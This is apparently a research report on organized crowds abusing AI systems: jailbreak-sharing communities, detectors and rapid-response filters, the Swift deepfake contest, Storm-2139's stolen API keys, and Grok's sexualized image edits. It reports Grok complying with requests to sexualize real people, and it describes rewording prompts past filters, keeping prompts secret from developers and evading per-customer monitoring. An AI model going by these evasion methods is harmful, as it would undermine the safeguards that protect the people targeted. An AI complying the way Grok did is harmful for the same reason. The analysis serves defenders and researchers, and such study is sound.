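The Twitch raids would have been hard to find with Hine and colleagues' methods. There may have been no public thread to compare the timing with, and almost 65% of the accounts appeared in only one channel, so looking for accounts that recurred across channels would have found much less. Searching for similar text worked because the bots repeated one another, but it would miss a crowd of real people who each wrote their own insults.

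Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, trained one model to detect tweets targeted by coordinated reply attacks and another to detect the accounts taking part. The AUC was 0.88 for the tweets and 0.97 for the accounts.

People who have never coordinated can also write similar posts, because members of one community pick up the same slang and grievances. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of hostility among fans of a genre of romance games, looks for clusters of toxic posts on Weibo and Reddit and calls what it finds only "potential coordination." That term seems about right when the posts are the only evidence.

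### Comments are public and prompts are private

Companies that run AI services could use the lag method because they know when every prompt arrived. When somebody posts a jailbreak on a public forum, they can check whether similar prompts start coming in soon afterward.

Outside researchers can't measure coordinated attacks on AI services the way YouTube raids were measured, because they can read the forum but can't see the prompts. Ling and colleagues had a similar problem with online meetings. They could read the invitations and the boasting afterward, but they couldn't see what happened in the meetings. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey, concentrates on social media partly because interactions are easier to observe there.

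Timing is also a weaker clue for AI services than it was for YouTube. Raiders need to arrive at about the same time because the pile-on does the damage. A jailbreak works just as well for someone who tries it alone three weeks later, unless the developer has fixed it. A burst of similar prompts right after a forum post would be good evidence that the post had spread the method, but the absence of a burst would be little evidence that it hadn't. Similar wording is probably a more useful clue, as it was for Brown and colleagues' monitor, because people who copy a prompt tend to leave much of it unchanged.

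Even a clear match doesn't show what the person wanted. Hateful YouTube comments are harmful in themselves, so counting them measured the damage directly. But someone who pastes in a jailbreak may only be curious whether it works, so the company would have to look at what they asked for next.

False alarms would be at least as big a problem as they were on YouTube. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 1,000 of whom belong to an organized crowd, and its monitor performs as well as Mariconti and colleagues' system. The monitor would flag about 880 of the attackers and about 1.56 million innocent people. The company could reasonably run an extra automated check on requests from the flagged users, but it couldn't ban them all.

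Some of the defenses from these cases would need changes too. Most of the people who called for attacks on online meetings were legitimate participants, often students, and many gave out the password. Ling and colleagues therefore recommended giving each participant a personal link that only one person can use at a time. An AI company could similarly stop several people from using one login at once. This would limit account sharing but not prompt sharing, since each member of the crowd can paste the same text into their own account.

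## Communities that share jailbreak prompts, 2022 to 2026

People began trading jailbreak prompts on Reddit and Discord soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers can read many of these forums but not people's conversations with chatbots, so they know a fair amount about how jailbreaks spread but much less about how often people use them.

These communities count as an organized crowd because their members copy and improve each other's methods, even though most of them never plan anything together. A copied prompt keeps working until the developer fixes the weakness it exploits, so the harm depends on how many people get the prompt and how long the fix takes.

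### How a prompt travels

Many shared prompts have a blank at the end where each user puts their own question. Members post prompts that work, and others try them and report back. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, ranked these prompts. As Piet, Chow and colleagues explain in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), users voted prompts up or down, and the site put the most popular ones near the top. A newcomer could take the top prompt without understanding why it worked.

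When a developer patches a jailbreak, members of these communities rewrite it. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Anything Now* that jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. Members were probably adding text to get past the new defenses.

A small change can make an old jailbreak prompt work again. In June 2026 the security firm Mindgard got ChatGPT to make violent and sexualized images by slightly altering a widely known template, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). OpenAI added safeguards, and Mindgard said it then found ways around those too. A month later, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same jailbreak worked on Grok, a rival company's chatbot that needs its own fix.

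Some people in these communities don't need a prompt because other members make the images for them. The Star (2025), relaying a report by WIRED, described a Reddit user who posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Another member replied with the fake image. Reddit removed both posts and banned the forum.

Some jailbreak prompts are shared on Discord servers, which people need an invitation link to join, some circulate only in direct messages, and others are for sale. *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks*, a report by the security company Bitsight, lists private prompts and API access among the things that attackers now look for. By late 2023, according to Shen and colleagues, users of prompt-sharing websites were also combining a jailbreak with a model and offering the two as a service.

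### The prompts of 2023

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The prompts were posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

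The 1,405 prompts probably include many that served only one purpose. When Piet and colleagues reviewed data from the same project, they kept about 900 of 2,674 distinct prompts as reusable jailbreaks. Many of the rest were long role-playing stories written to get explicit content.

Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The busiest one posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and soon moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models. If none of their prompts overlapped, the 28 accounts produced about 250, or 18% of the total. Banning these most persistent members would still have left more than four fifths of the prompts.

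Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities," by which they mean clusters of similar prompts, not groups of forum members. They measured how much editing it would take to turn one prompt into another, then grouped the prompts that were close. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters lasted 42 days and involved two accounts, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further and attract more variants. That seems plausible, although a cluster that lasts longer for any reason also has more time to collect variants.

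New families usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later, so a developer who watched only the websites would have seen them late. The lag may not have lasted, because from September 2023 the websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks, and some families started there.

One family, which Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy," took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Members commenting on Discord asked each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues think the delay may have been intentional. This is only one family, but it shows that even a loose group can keep a prompt mostly to itself for months.

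### Most shared prompts fail

The popular prompts worked well in 2023. Shen and colleagues tested five from each of the 11 largest families on 390 questions from categories that OpenAI's rules prohibited. The 55 prompts got answers from GPT-3.5 69% of the time on average, and the best one did so 99.8% of the time. Five had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those five had been online for over 240 days. That average somewhat overstates the prompts' effect, because the models often answered questions on subjects such as political lobbying without any jailbreak.

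After a ChatGPT update on November 6, 2023, the success rate fell below 10% for 39 of the 55 prompts. But the fix seems to have depended on the prompts' wording. When Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% back to 86%.

Later figures are much lower. For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 distinct prompts between January and May 2025, 43% from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from security forums. They tried the prompts on nine commercial models and got harmful content in 2.0% of tests, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another 45% of the responses were ambiguous or only partly compliant.

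Gasmi and colleagues rewrote every prompt in 71 ways, including translation and various encodings, and counted each version as a separate test. The 2.0% is therefore the success rate across all versions, not the chance that a prompt works as posted. Some of the changes must have ruined prompts that worked. But an attacker needs only one version to succeed, and 2% of 71 is an average of 1.4 working versions per prompt and model. The successes may well have been concentrated in a few prompts, which would leave most of the 198 useless.

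Gasmi and colleagues collected only from public Discord servers, so their results don't show how well the prompts in closed groups work. They also describe a filter that finds 2,800 unique vulnerabilities in what appears to be one day's posts, which is hard to reconcile with 198 in five months.

Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* covers the following year, July 2025 to July 2026. It reports similar activity on forums, GitHub and Telegram and in direct messages, but doesn't quantify it. Stevens calls the early copy-and-paste prompts noisy and unverified, and says they often didn't work. One forum post was still advertising a free prompt from 2023. But some users had moved on to repeatable workflows that disguise a request, try it on several models and retry automatically when it fails. Automatic retries matter when interpreting a low success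 rate, because a script can make hundreds of attempts with little effort. Bitsight sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) concludes that defenders are winning. It found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and that the toxicity of models' answers fell over time. But simple prompts can work, as Tay's users showed with three words and Mindgard showed with a small edit to an old template.

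Voting and comments exist to help members find the few shared prompts that work, so a member can use the one others have marked as best instead of an average one. The objection that most shared prompts fail or go stale is largely correct, but it has little bearing on those few.

### Users multiplied by days

The contest between spread and repair can be put into a simple model. Count the people who have a working prompt and multiply by the number of days it works:

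harm = h × users × days

Here h is the average harm one user does in a day, and users × days is a number of user-days.

Repair times vary a lot. At the Chinese security company Sangfor, closing a gap by hand took from a few days to a couple of weeks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system there that takes 16 to 24 hours. One researcher, quoted in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), claims that bypasses he described in July still worked on Anthropic's chatbots in December, and that the company doesn't answer his emails.

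The table compares a public post that reaches 5,000 people with a private group of 50. The group sizes are invented. The 142 days come from the Anarchy family, on the assumption that the prompt worked the whole time.

| Scenario | Days the prompt works | User-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public post, repair in two weeks | 14 | 70,000 |
| Public post, repair in one day | 1 | 5,000 |
| Private group of 50 | 142 | 7,100 |
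| Private group, then a leak to 5,000 people and repair in one day | 143 | 12,100 |

With slow repair, the public post does about ten times as much harm as the private group. With one-day repair it does less.

These comparisons assume that h is the same for everyone, which is unlikely. Who has the prompt can matter more than how fast the developer makes the repair. Suppose 1% of the people who see the public post would do harm with it, compared with half of the private group. The public post with a two-week repair then produces 700 harmful user-days, and the private group produces 3,550.

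The table also assumes that everyone gets the prompt at once. If 500 new people start using it each day instead, the total after T days is 500 × T²/2 user-days, or 25,000 after ten days and 6,250 after five. Halving the repair time then prevents three quarters of the harm, because it cuts off the days with the most users.

Members can rewrite a blocked prompt, so no fix is permanent. Suppose each version works for two days before the developer blocks it, and members then need eight days to write the next one. The community has a working prompt 2 days out of every 10, so over 100 days, 5,000 users get 100,000 user-days of access. If the developer's fix also blocks the obvious rewrites, so that the next version takes 38 days, the community has a working prompt 2 days out of every 40 and the total drops to 25,000. Cutting the repair time from two days to less than half a day would reduce the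 total by about the same amount.

### Detectors that retrain every week

Piet and colleagues tested how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

They then had the detector label each week's new requests as jailbreaks or harmless, and retrained it on those labels, mistakes included. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, and retraining on correct human labels did no better.

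The method depends on how well the first detector is trained. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, a detector that started with only one week of data missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained on its own labels, compared with 0.2% when retrained on human labels.

The test was probably easier than real use. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 JailbreakChat templates filled in with different harmful questions, so the detector had often seen the template before. Piet and colleagues also started each template's history on the day it went viral, judging by its votes, so the results don't show whether the detector would catch a prompt while only a few people had it. The attackers in the study didn't know about the detector or try to evade it.

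The detector did badly on jailbreaks unlike any in its training data. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attacks that produce a different style of text. It caught only 10% of the prompts that got harmful answers in one attack and 14% in the other.

For such cases they built a second tool that checks what a prompt does instead of how it reads. When a request gets a harmful answer, the tool replaces the harmful question with ten others. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the rest of the prompt as a reusable jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the same two attacks, with a false positive rate of about 1%. It can't stop the first use because it runs only after a harmful answer, but it could shorten the time a prompt keeps working.

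Attackers who learn from their failures are harder to stop. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two fixed defenses against two automated attacks that revise their prompts after each refusal, and both defenses failed. Forum members can do something similar by hand when they post prompts the model refused and others adjust the wording.

### Learning from one example

If a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example, rewriting them would lose much of its value. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this defense in *Rapid Response* with six jailbreak strategies and three models, each behind a filter that checks incoming prompts.

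The researchers gave the defense one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each with different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the filter on these along with harmless prompts. Retraining cut the strategies' success rate by 99.6%. For variants that the filter hadn't seen, such as the same trick with a different code or added misspellings, the success rate fell by 93.6%. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests.

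Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the original examples, and 1.3% of the time with the full set of imitations. Peng and colleagues also tried blocking prompts by matching patterns in their text. This worked well on the original strategies but clearly worse on the variants, much as reworded prompts got past OpenAI's 2023 update.

Researchers prepared the variants in advance, whereas people on a forum would be trying to beat the updated filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who understand the method may find ways around it. They also say that rapid response makes sense only if the developer can find new jailbreaks and update its system quickly, and if a single failure would not do too much harm. If one answer could help someone cause a catastrophe, counting user-days is the wrong approach, because the harm may be done before the developer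 can respond.

Later work has tried to keep such filters up to date after deployment. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. Ming and colleagues object that a harmful request in ordinary language may never look unusual enough to trigger it.

Their own system has been in use at Sangfor since April 2026. Once staff confirm a new threat, it generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and retrains a small filter, concentrating on cases the current version gets wrong. In two months it closed 14 of 15 new gaps without anyone taking over. Each took about two hours of human work.

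The 16 to 24 hours start only when staff learn about the threat. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so Sangfor's staff collect the techniques from customers, internal testing, research papers and security forums, and write up each one with at least 30 examples. If a technique stays private for 142 days, cutting the repair from two weeks to one day reduces the total time it works from 156 days to 143.

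### Public sharing warns the defender

Public posts help developers as well as attackers. Sangfor's staff read security forums, and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that updates itself weekly or monthly from popular public jailbreak datasets and new research papers. Prompts that stay in private chats won't appear in these forums, datasets or papers.

Private sharing isn't always worse for the defender, because using a prompt also leaves evidence. Suppose a developer finds jailbreaks only by watching its own traffic, and each user-day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the prompt. The developer should then expect to notice it after about 1,000 user-days, whatever the size of the group. A crowd of 5,000 reaches that total in about five hours and a group of 50 in 20 days. If the repair then takes a day, the public prompt is used for about 6,000 user-days in total and the private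 one for about 1,050.

Secrecy therefore helps most against developers who learn about jailbreaks by reading forums, and less against those who check their models' answers for harm, as Piet and colleagues' second tool does. GuardrailAgent also checks answers, and when its filter catches a jailbreak there that it missed in the prompt, it saves the prompt as a candidate for the next update.

On December 18, 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which by then had more than 229,000 users, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), up from the 13,500 that Shen and colleagues had counted two years earlier. The social network X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from January 15, 2026. PiunikaWeb reports that displaced Reddit users were filling up Discord servers but does not give a number.

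After a ban like this, fewer people come across a working prompt by accident, which is useful if casual users cause most of the harm. Developers also lose a place where hobbyists tested prompts in the open, and the people most willing to follow a community to a new server may be the ones who most want to use the prompts it finds.

Developers can follow these communities to some extent. Shen and colleagues read the Anarchy group's Discord channels and saw members asking for secrecy. But they had found the Discord servers through a public directory, so they would have missed any group that wasn't listed there.

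## Image generators abused by groups: the January 2024 celebrity images and Storm-2139

Many of the jailbreak prompts that people trade get a chatbot to write text that only the user reads. An image generator can produce a sexual picture of a real person without their consent, and anyone who sees it can share it.

People have abused image generators with very different degrees of organization. In January 2024, users of 4chan and Telegram made images of Taylor Swift as part of a game. Later that year, a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold access to image generators through stolen accounts. In January 2026, users of X publicly asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. The Grok users were the least organized and produced by far the most images, probably because Grok was so easy to misuse that hardly anyone needed help.

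### The Taylor Swift images

Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* reports that the news site 404 Media traced the Swift images to a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women, and that the group used a free Microsoft image tool. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, traced the images further back, to 4chan.

For weeks, 4chan users had competed daily to find wording that would get past the filters on popular image generators, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024). They targeted tools including Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E to make sexual images of prominent women such as singers and politicians. Graphika called the competition a "game" of sorts, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*.

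A daily contest is a good way to organize a search, even if nobody assigns any work. It gives people a reason to keep trying after they fail, and the winners show everyone else what worked. It also changes how people react to a new filter. OODA Loop's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge* (2024) quotes Graphika's López G. as saying that the community saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat.'" A company that blocks one wording at a time may therefore be giving participants their next challenge.

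The contest doesn't explain how so many people saw the images. One image stayed on X for 17 hours and had more than 45 million views. If the views had arrived at a steady rate, removing it after an hour would have prevented about 42 million of them. Viral posts usually start slowly, so the real number would probably be higher. A group that can reach such an audience needs only one successful image, so the group's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do.

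By February 2025, the version of DALL-E that Microsoft sold through its cloud service, Azure, filtered both prompts and generated images. It also rewrote prompts to reduce certain risks, including depictions of public figures. This description comes from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing against people who had allegedly found ways around these safeguards. It's unclear whether Microsoft added any of them because of the Swift images.

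### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from Azure customers to make prohibited images. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the customer. Anyone who has the key can make requests in the customer's name and at the customer's expense.

Nearly all public information about Storm-2139 comes from Microsoft, which was suing its members, and the complaint contains allegations, not court findings. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software. Providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

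This division of labor meant that a buyer didn't need to write code or steal a key. The provider's server sent the buyer's requests to Microsoft with a key the network had stolen from a customer, so they appeared to come from that customer. The server also logged prompts and the filters' decisions, so whoever ran it could learn from every buyer's attempts. Members of a forum can also learn from each other's attempts, but only from those that members report.

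Stolen keys also let the attackers bypass Microsoft's identity checks. The company gave access to its Azure OpenAI service only to customers who met its criteria, and required them to provide accurate names and contact details. Those checks had worked as intended, but the people they had verified were the customers whose keys were stolen.

Microsoft's abuse monitoring had a similar weakness. It checked each customer's usage for suspicious patterns, and once staff confirmed a problem, Microsoft notified the customer by email. In this case, the email could alert the company whose key had been stolen, but suspending the account would cut off the victim's service and leave the thieves with any other keys they had. The complaint describes keys stolen from multiple customers, so monitoring each customer separately would also detect only part of the network's activity.

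Microsoft sued seven end users and alleged that four of them made harmful images. The other three had gained unlawful access but didn't appear to have made anything that broke the rules, so a content filter would have missed them.

The scale of the abuse is uncertain. Microsoft alleges "thousands of harmful images" and seeks damages for at least 2,500 acts of circumvention. Someone told its lawyers by email that one proxy server, which relayed users' requests, had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft didn't confirm this, and it suspected that several of the emailers were group members trying to shift the blame.

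### Cutting the chain

Microsoft attacked the network at several points, with different results.

| Link in the chain | How to cut it | What would be left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen keys | Replace them | Software, sellers and buyers, who could resume with new keys |
| Software | Remove it from public code sites | Copies and modified versions |
| Websites and servers | Seize them by court order | Other servers running the same software |
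| Creators and providers | Sue or prosecute them | Software that others can run |
| End users | Identify and sue them one by one | Everyone else who wants the service |

Replacing the keys had the clearest effect. Microsoft says that the network used the stolen keys from at least July to September 2024 and would have continued if the company hadn't invalidated and replaced them. Every buyer's access to Azure depended on a working key, so replacing the keys cut them all off without anyone having to identify them. But Microsoft expected the network to resume if it got more keys.

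Customers can make stolen keys less useful by replacing their keys on a schedule. If a company replaces its keys every 30 days and thieves are equally likely to steal one on any day, a stolen key works for 15 days on average. The complaint dates the fraud from July 26 to at least September 17, or 53 days, so monthly replacement would have forced the network to steal new keys at least once. But replacement would do little if thieves could keep taking new keys from the same place. Microsoft's blog post says that members scraped exposed credentials from public sources, while the complaint says it is unknown how they got all the keys.

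The software was probably the hardest part of the operation to shut down. The complaint describes public code repositories and several defendants running their own versions of the relay. One version used Google's cloud service with what appeared to be stolen Google credentials, so replacing every stolen Azure key wouldn't have affected it.

Microsoft filed its original complaint on December 19, 2024, against ten people it couldn't yet name, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. The court then let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

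As soon as the filings became public in January, members began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, on channels that Microsoft was monitoring. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and suspected members emailed those lawyers to accuse one another.

Microsoft treats this reaction as evidence that its lawsuit was a powerful deterrent. The reaction does suggest that the lawsuit damaged trust among the network's buyers, sellers and programmers, who depend on each other. But frightened or angry members may carry on elsewhere, and the harassment of Microsoft's lawyers doesn't suggest that they have given up.

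### Stolen access in 2026

According to Bitsight, attackers were still looking for API access in 2026, but there seems to be no good estimate of the size of the trade in it. Resellers also sell to people who want to copy a model rather than make prohibited images with it.

For sexual images, stolen access probably matters less than it did in 2024, because people can now make them with models they download for free. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where people request such images of real people. They identified 24,105 sexual images and videos posted over 41 days in early 2026. An automated detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family of models and 66.5% of the videos to Wan. People can run these models on their own computers, so no company can revoke their access or monitor their requests.

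The board divided labor much as Storm-2139 did, though there is no evidence that its users were responsible for the Swift images. Requesters posted a photo or a name, and providers with the right hardware and skills made the picture. At least 23% of the 16,876 requests got a response. Some providers also advertised private commissions, usually for a fee.

Cui and colleagues found 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five items. Together these accounts posted 4,981 items, about 21% of the total, and the busiest posted 780. Seventeen of the 61 also taught others how to make such images. Removing all 61 would have left almost four fifths of the material in place, including anything made by people they had taught. However, 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, so the study could have missed equally busy providers.

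Requests peaked when the busiest provider opened new threads. Cui and colleagues conclude that the provider's activity directly drove demand. That's plausible, but people may have already wanted the images and been waiting for somewhere to ask.

Taking the models down may not help much either. Nearly all the sexual models shared on the board came through one archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once, but people could still download them.

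### Grok and copying in public

Grok has an account on X, and users can ask it to edit a picture by replying to a post. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making and spreading a sexual image of someone used to require finding a tool, getting a photo, generating the image in private and posting it. On X, a single public request did all of this.

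On December 31, 2025, X's owner, Elon Musk, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. The timing suggests that Musk's post had a large effect, but xAI, Grok's developer, had also introduced the image-editing feature in December, so some growth was likely anyway.

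Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, classified 12,995 of 20,000 images randomly sampled from an 11-day period as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period would be sexualized.

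Sampling error can't explain the difference between 41% and 65%, because the margin of error for 20,000 random images is less than one percentage point. The center counted men and children as well as women, and it included people in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate that more than 23,000 images showed children is less precise because it comes from only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

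The center didn't examine the prompts or original photos or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who asked for them, or people who don't exist. Even if one in ten showed a real person without consent, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

Other researchers counted different things. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2025) found that 53% of 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day showed people in minimal attire. The detection company Copyleaks estimated about one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute in the stream it watched on December 31, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total works out to 190 sexualized images per minute, but it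 covers all of Grok's posts and includes images whether or not the person shown consented.

### Imitation without organization

Imitation means copying what you have seen others do, without joining a group or giving anything back. One way to tell it from organization is to ask what would happen if the attackers lost their meeting place. Closing the 4chan threads would have made the Swift contest much harder to run. X had no such place to close, because every image Grok posted showed other users both the request and the result.

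A simple model shows how imitation can grow without a group. Let r be the average number of new requests that each public image inspires:

r = people who see the image × share who copy the request

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 people see each image and 1 in 400 of them makes a similar request. Then r is 1.25, and after ten rounds of copying, there are about nine times as many requests per round as at the start. If only one in five of those people can use the feature, r drops to 0.25 and the requests die out. Hiding the images from other users would also reduce r, even if Grok still made every image. The model leaves out people who heard about Grok from Musk or the news, and there were probably many.

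Some users also organized. The Guardian reported on a sample of about 500 posts in which users coached one another on prompts, and Indicator cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users traded tips on Grok. But coaching seems unlikely to account for most of the millions of images, because an ordinary request worked.

Figures from early 2026 also allow a comparison between the 4chan board and Grok. The board's users posted about 590 sexual images and videos a day, while Grok posted about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day during the wave. The board's material was more explicit, so the ratio of about 340 to 1 overstates the difference in harm. The volume on X was clearly high because the misuse was easy to copy, whereas Storm-2139's buyers depended on other people's work for access. People have most reason to organize when a system is hard to misuse, so a small number of images from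 an organized group may partly reflect how well the safeguards work.

### How X and regulators responded

On January 8, X restricted Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to edit real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made images of people in somewhat less revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

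Charging for a feature is a reasonable defense against people who copy a request on a whim, but it would be less effective against a group like Storm-2139, whose members were already paying providers or using other people's accounts.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and TechSpot also lists France, Australia and Brazil. The European Commission began a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X stressed that it would punish users who made illegal content.

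The abuse continued after the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues collected public Grok conversations from February 19 to March 27, 2026, and examined 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of them, or about 3%, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured gives 2.9%. The 3% can't be compared with the earlier 65%, because the January estimates used much broader definitions. The researchers have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the abuse increased or decreased.

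Private individuals made up 23% of the people targeted in these conversations, although the model that categorized the targets was right only 52% of the time. Blocking famous names might have hindered the people who made the Swift images, but it can't protect someone whose photo a classmate or former partner uploads.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Most appeared only once, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, including 20% from the nine busiest users, who averaged about 34 each. Repeat requesters' true share is probably higher, because a sample of conversations will often include only one request from someone who made several. X could find and ban the nine busiest accounts by hand. Banning people who ask only once comes too late, because Grok has already posted the image, so their requests have to be blocked.

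## Distillation campaigns of 2026: thousands of accounts with one purpose

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Developers give the teacher many tasks, save its answers, and train the student to produce similar ones. The student can pick up much of the teacher's ability for far less than it would cost to develop that ability from scratch.

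Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. A distillation campaign instead collects the outputs of another company's model on a large scale, without permission, to train a different model. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US government all reported such campaigns. Some used thousands of accounts, so they looked like crowds even when one company was behind most of the requests.

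People who bought access from Storm-2139 often wanted forbidden images, but distillers can learn a lot from answers that any customer could get. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Filtering requests one at a time is unlikely to catch this prompt, because the harm comes from collecting answers in bulk.

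Most of that damage falls on the developer, which loses its lead over competitors. Anthropic argues that the public is at risk too, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic bases this on its own research but gives no figures.

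### Anthropic's February accusation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these companies were breaking its rules whatever they did with the answers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was collecting |
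| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

MiniMax accounted for almost four fifths of the exchanges. DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1%.

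The companies used commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models. These services spread their customers' requests across large pools of accounts and several cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

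Storm-2139 divided its work similarly, with one party obtaining access and another using it. But the distillation accounts were mostly Sybil accounts that the proxy services ran in bulk, so 24,000 accounts may represent a small number of people. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the company.

Central control lets an attacker redirect many accounts quickly. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Members of a forum would each have had to hear about the new model and decide to try it. But the switch alone is weak evidence of coordination, because many ordinary customers also try a new model on the first day.

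### Larger campaigns by summer

Anthropic's September report describes much larger campaigns. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the February total for all three companies. It attributes more than 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's campaign would have sent that many in under an hour.

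DeepSeek's two-week total in July is about 80 times its entire February figure. Better detection may explain some of that increase, since Anthropic had been building tools to find coordinated accounts.

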